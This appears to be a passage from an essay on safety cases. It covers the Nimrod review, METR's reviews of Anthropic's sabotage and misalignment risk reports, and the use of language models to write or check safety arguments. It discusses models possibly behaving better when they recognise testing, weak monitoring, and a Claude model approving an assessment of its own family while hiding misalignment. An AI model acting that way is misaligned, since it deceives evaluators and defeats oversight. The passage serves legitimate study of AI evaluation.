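Haddon-Cave also found that when BAE Systems presented the work as finished, about 40 per cent of the hazards were still marked "open" and another 30 per cent were unclassified. Any program that checks for missing links would have flagged these gaps in seconds. A formal safety case might therefore have led someone to ask for the missing work, although the program would still have accepted the fire's "improbable" rating.

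Haddon-Cave traced these faults to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believe this tend to treat a safety case as paperwork and look for evidence that confirms what they already think. Checking the safety case's logic does not address that problem. He wanted safety cases to be short, easy to understand and written by people who know the equipment.

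AI companies have another reason to reach a favourable conclusion, since they write safety arguments about products they want to sell. They also have far less than 30 years of experience with any of their models.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments

Outside experts now review some of these arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a later catastrophe through their own actions was very low but not fully negligible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, began with this report and published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of the report and an internal review, answered written questions and let METR interview staff.

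The reviewers have repeatedly found that the arguments do not fully support the conclusions. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and found the evidence generally clear but the reasoning weak in several places. One worry was that the model might behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. In May, METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI models automating research.

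In October, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed the argument with the eight routes and Claim 7 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well.

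The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. This objection is serious because, if Anthropic would probably have reached the same conclusion about a dangerous model, its conclusion is weak evidence about whether this one is dangerous. The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

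In Aberdein's terms, Jurkovic and colleagues undercut the argument without rebutting its conclusion. They replaced it with a different argument, as mathematicians eventually replaced Kempe's. Unlike a proof of the four-colour theorem, an argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited weakens as companies train more capable models, so someone has to make it again for every new model.

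Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so it was very different from a line-by-line check of a proof. They could judge whether the evidence supported the claims, but not whether Anthropic had described the evidence correctly. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

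Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data for a later, deeper review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, which put an important premise of the argument in doubt.

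More access came with more secrecy in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The reviewers disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but outsiders cannot recheck the reasoning. Even people who saw the evidence were unsure how to combine it, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

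By contrast, anyone with a big enough computer can check Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without trusting the company.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because they don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's August report partly addresses this by numbering its claims and letting readers see how they fit together. But many of these claims are that something is "unlikely", "very unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". A reviewer can dispute such a claim, and events might eventually make it look wrong, but a single year in which the thing doesn't happen does not confirm it.

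### When AI writes or reviews the argument

Language models can draft a safety case in minutes, and people have begun to use them to review safety cases too, including by looking for *defeaters*, which are possible reasons why a claim might be false or its support might fail. In a 2024 study, *CoDefeater*, Usman Gohar and colleagues asked language models to find defeaters in the safety cases for two systems. The models found some that experts had already identified and some plausible new ones.

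Others have used language models to estimate how confident people should be in a safety argument. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues examined an argument that an AI model is not capable enough to help much with cyberattacks. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Language models filled the role of all the experts. This makes the process easy to repeat and records the reasons, but the researchers still found it hard to put numbers on confidence. They thought the attempt was useful mainly because it improved the safety case.

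A panel of models can agree because its members are right or because they make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with three wrong options, random errors would match a third of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The study did not test models on safety cases, but there is no obvious reason why their errors would be more independent when judging a long argument.

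As with proof checkers, shared errors make a second AI reviewer less useful than it looks. If each reviewer misses 20 per cent of serious flaws and their errors are independent, 4 per cent of the flaws will get past both. If the second reviewer instead misses 60 per cent of the flaws that the first missed, 12 per cent will get past both, which is still fewer than the 20 per cent that would get past one reviewer alone.

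Review is even less reliable when a model checks an argument it wrote itself. A model that notices a flaw while writing will usually fix it, so the flaws that remain are mostly ones it did not notice. A second copy with the same weights will probably miss many of them too. A person who knows how the accounts department works may be a better second reviewer for the payments argument than a much cleverer model.

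An AI reviewer is most useful when it finds something wrong. If it points out that the agent could ask a colleague to make a payment, people can confirm this themselves, even if they don't trust the reviewer. But they can rely only on its track record when it reports that the list of routes is complete.

Anthropic's August report includes a review by its own model, Claude, of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Claude belongs to the family of models being assessed. If it were hiding the kind of misalignment the assessment covers, it would have a reason to approve the argument, so its approval should count for little. Any specific fault it finds is still useful, because Anthropic's staff can check it themselves.
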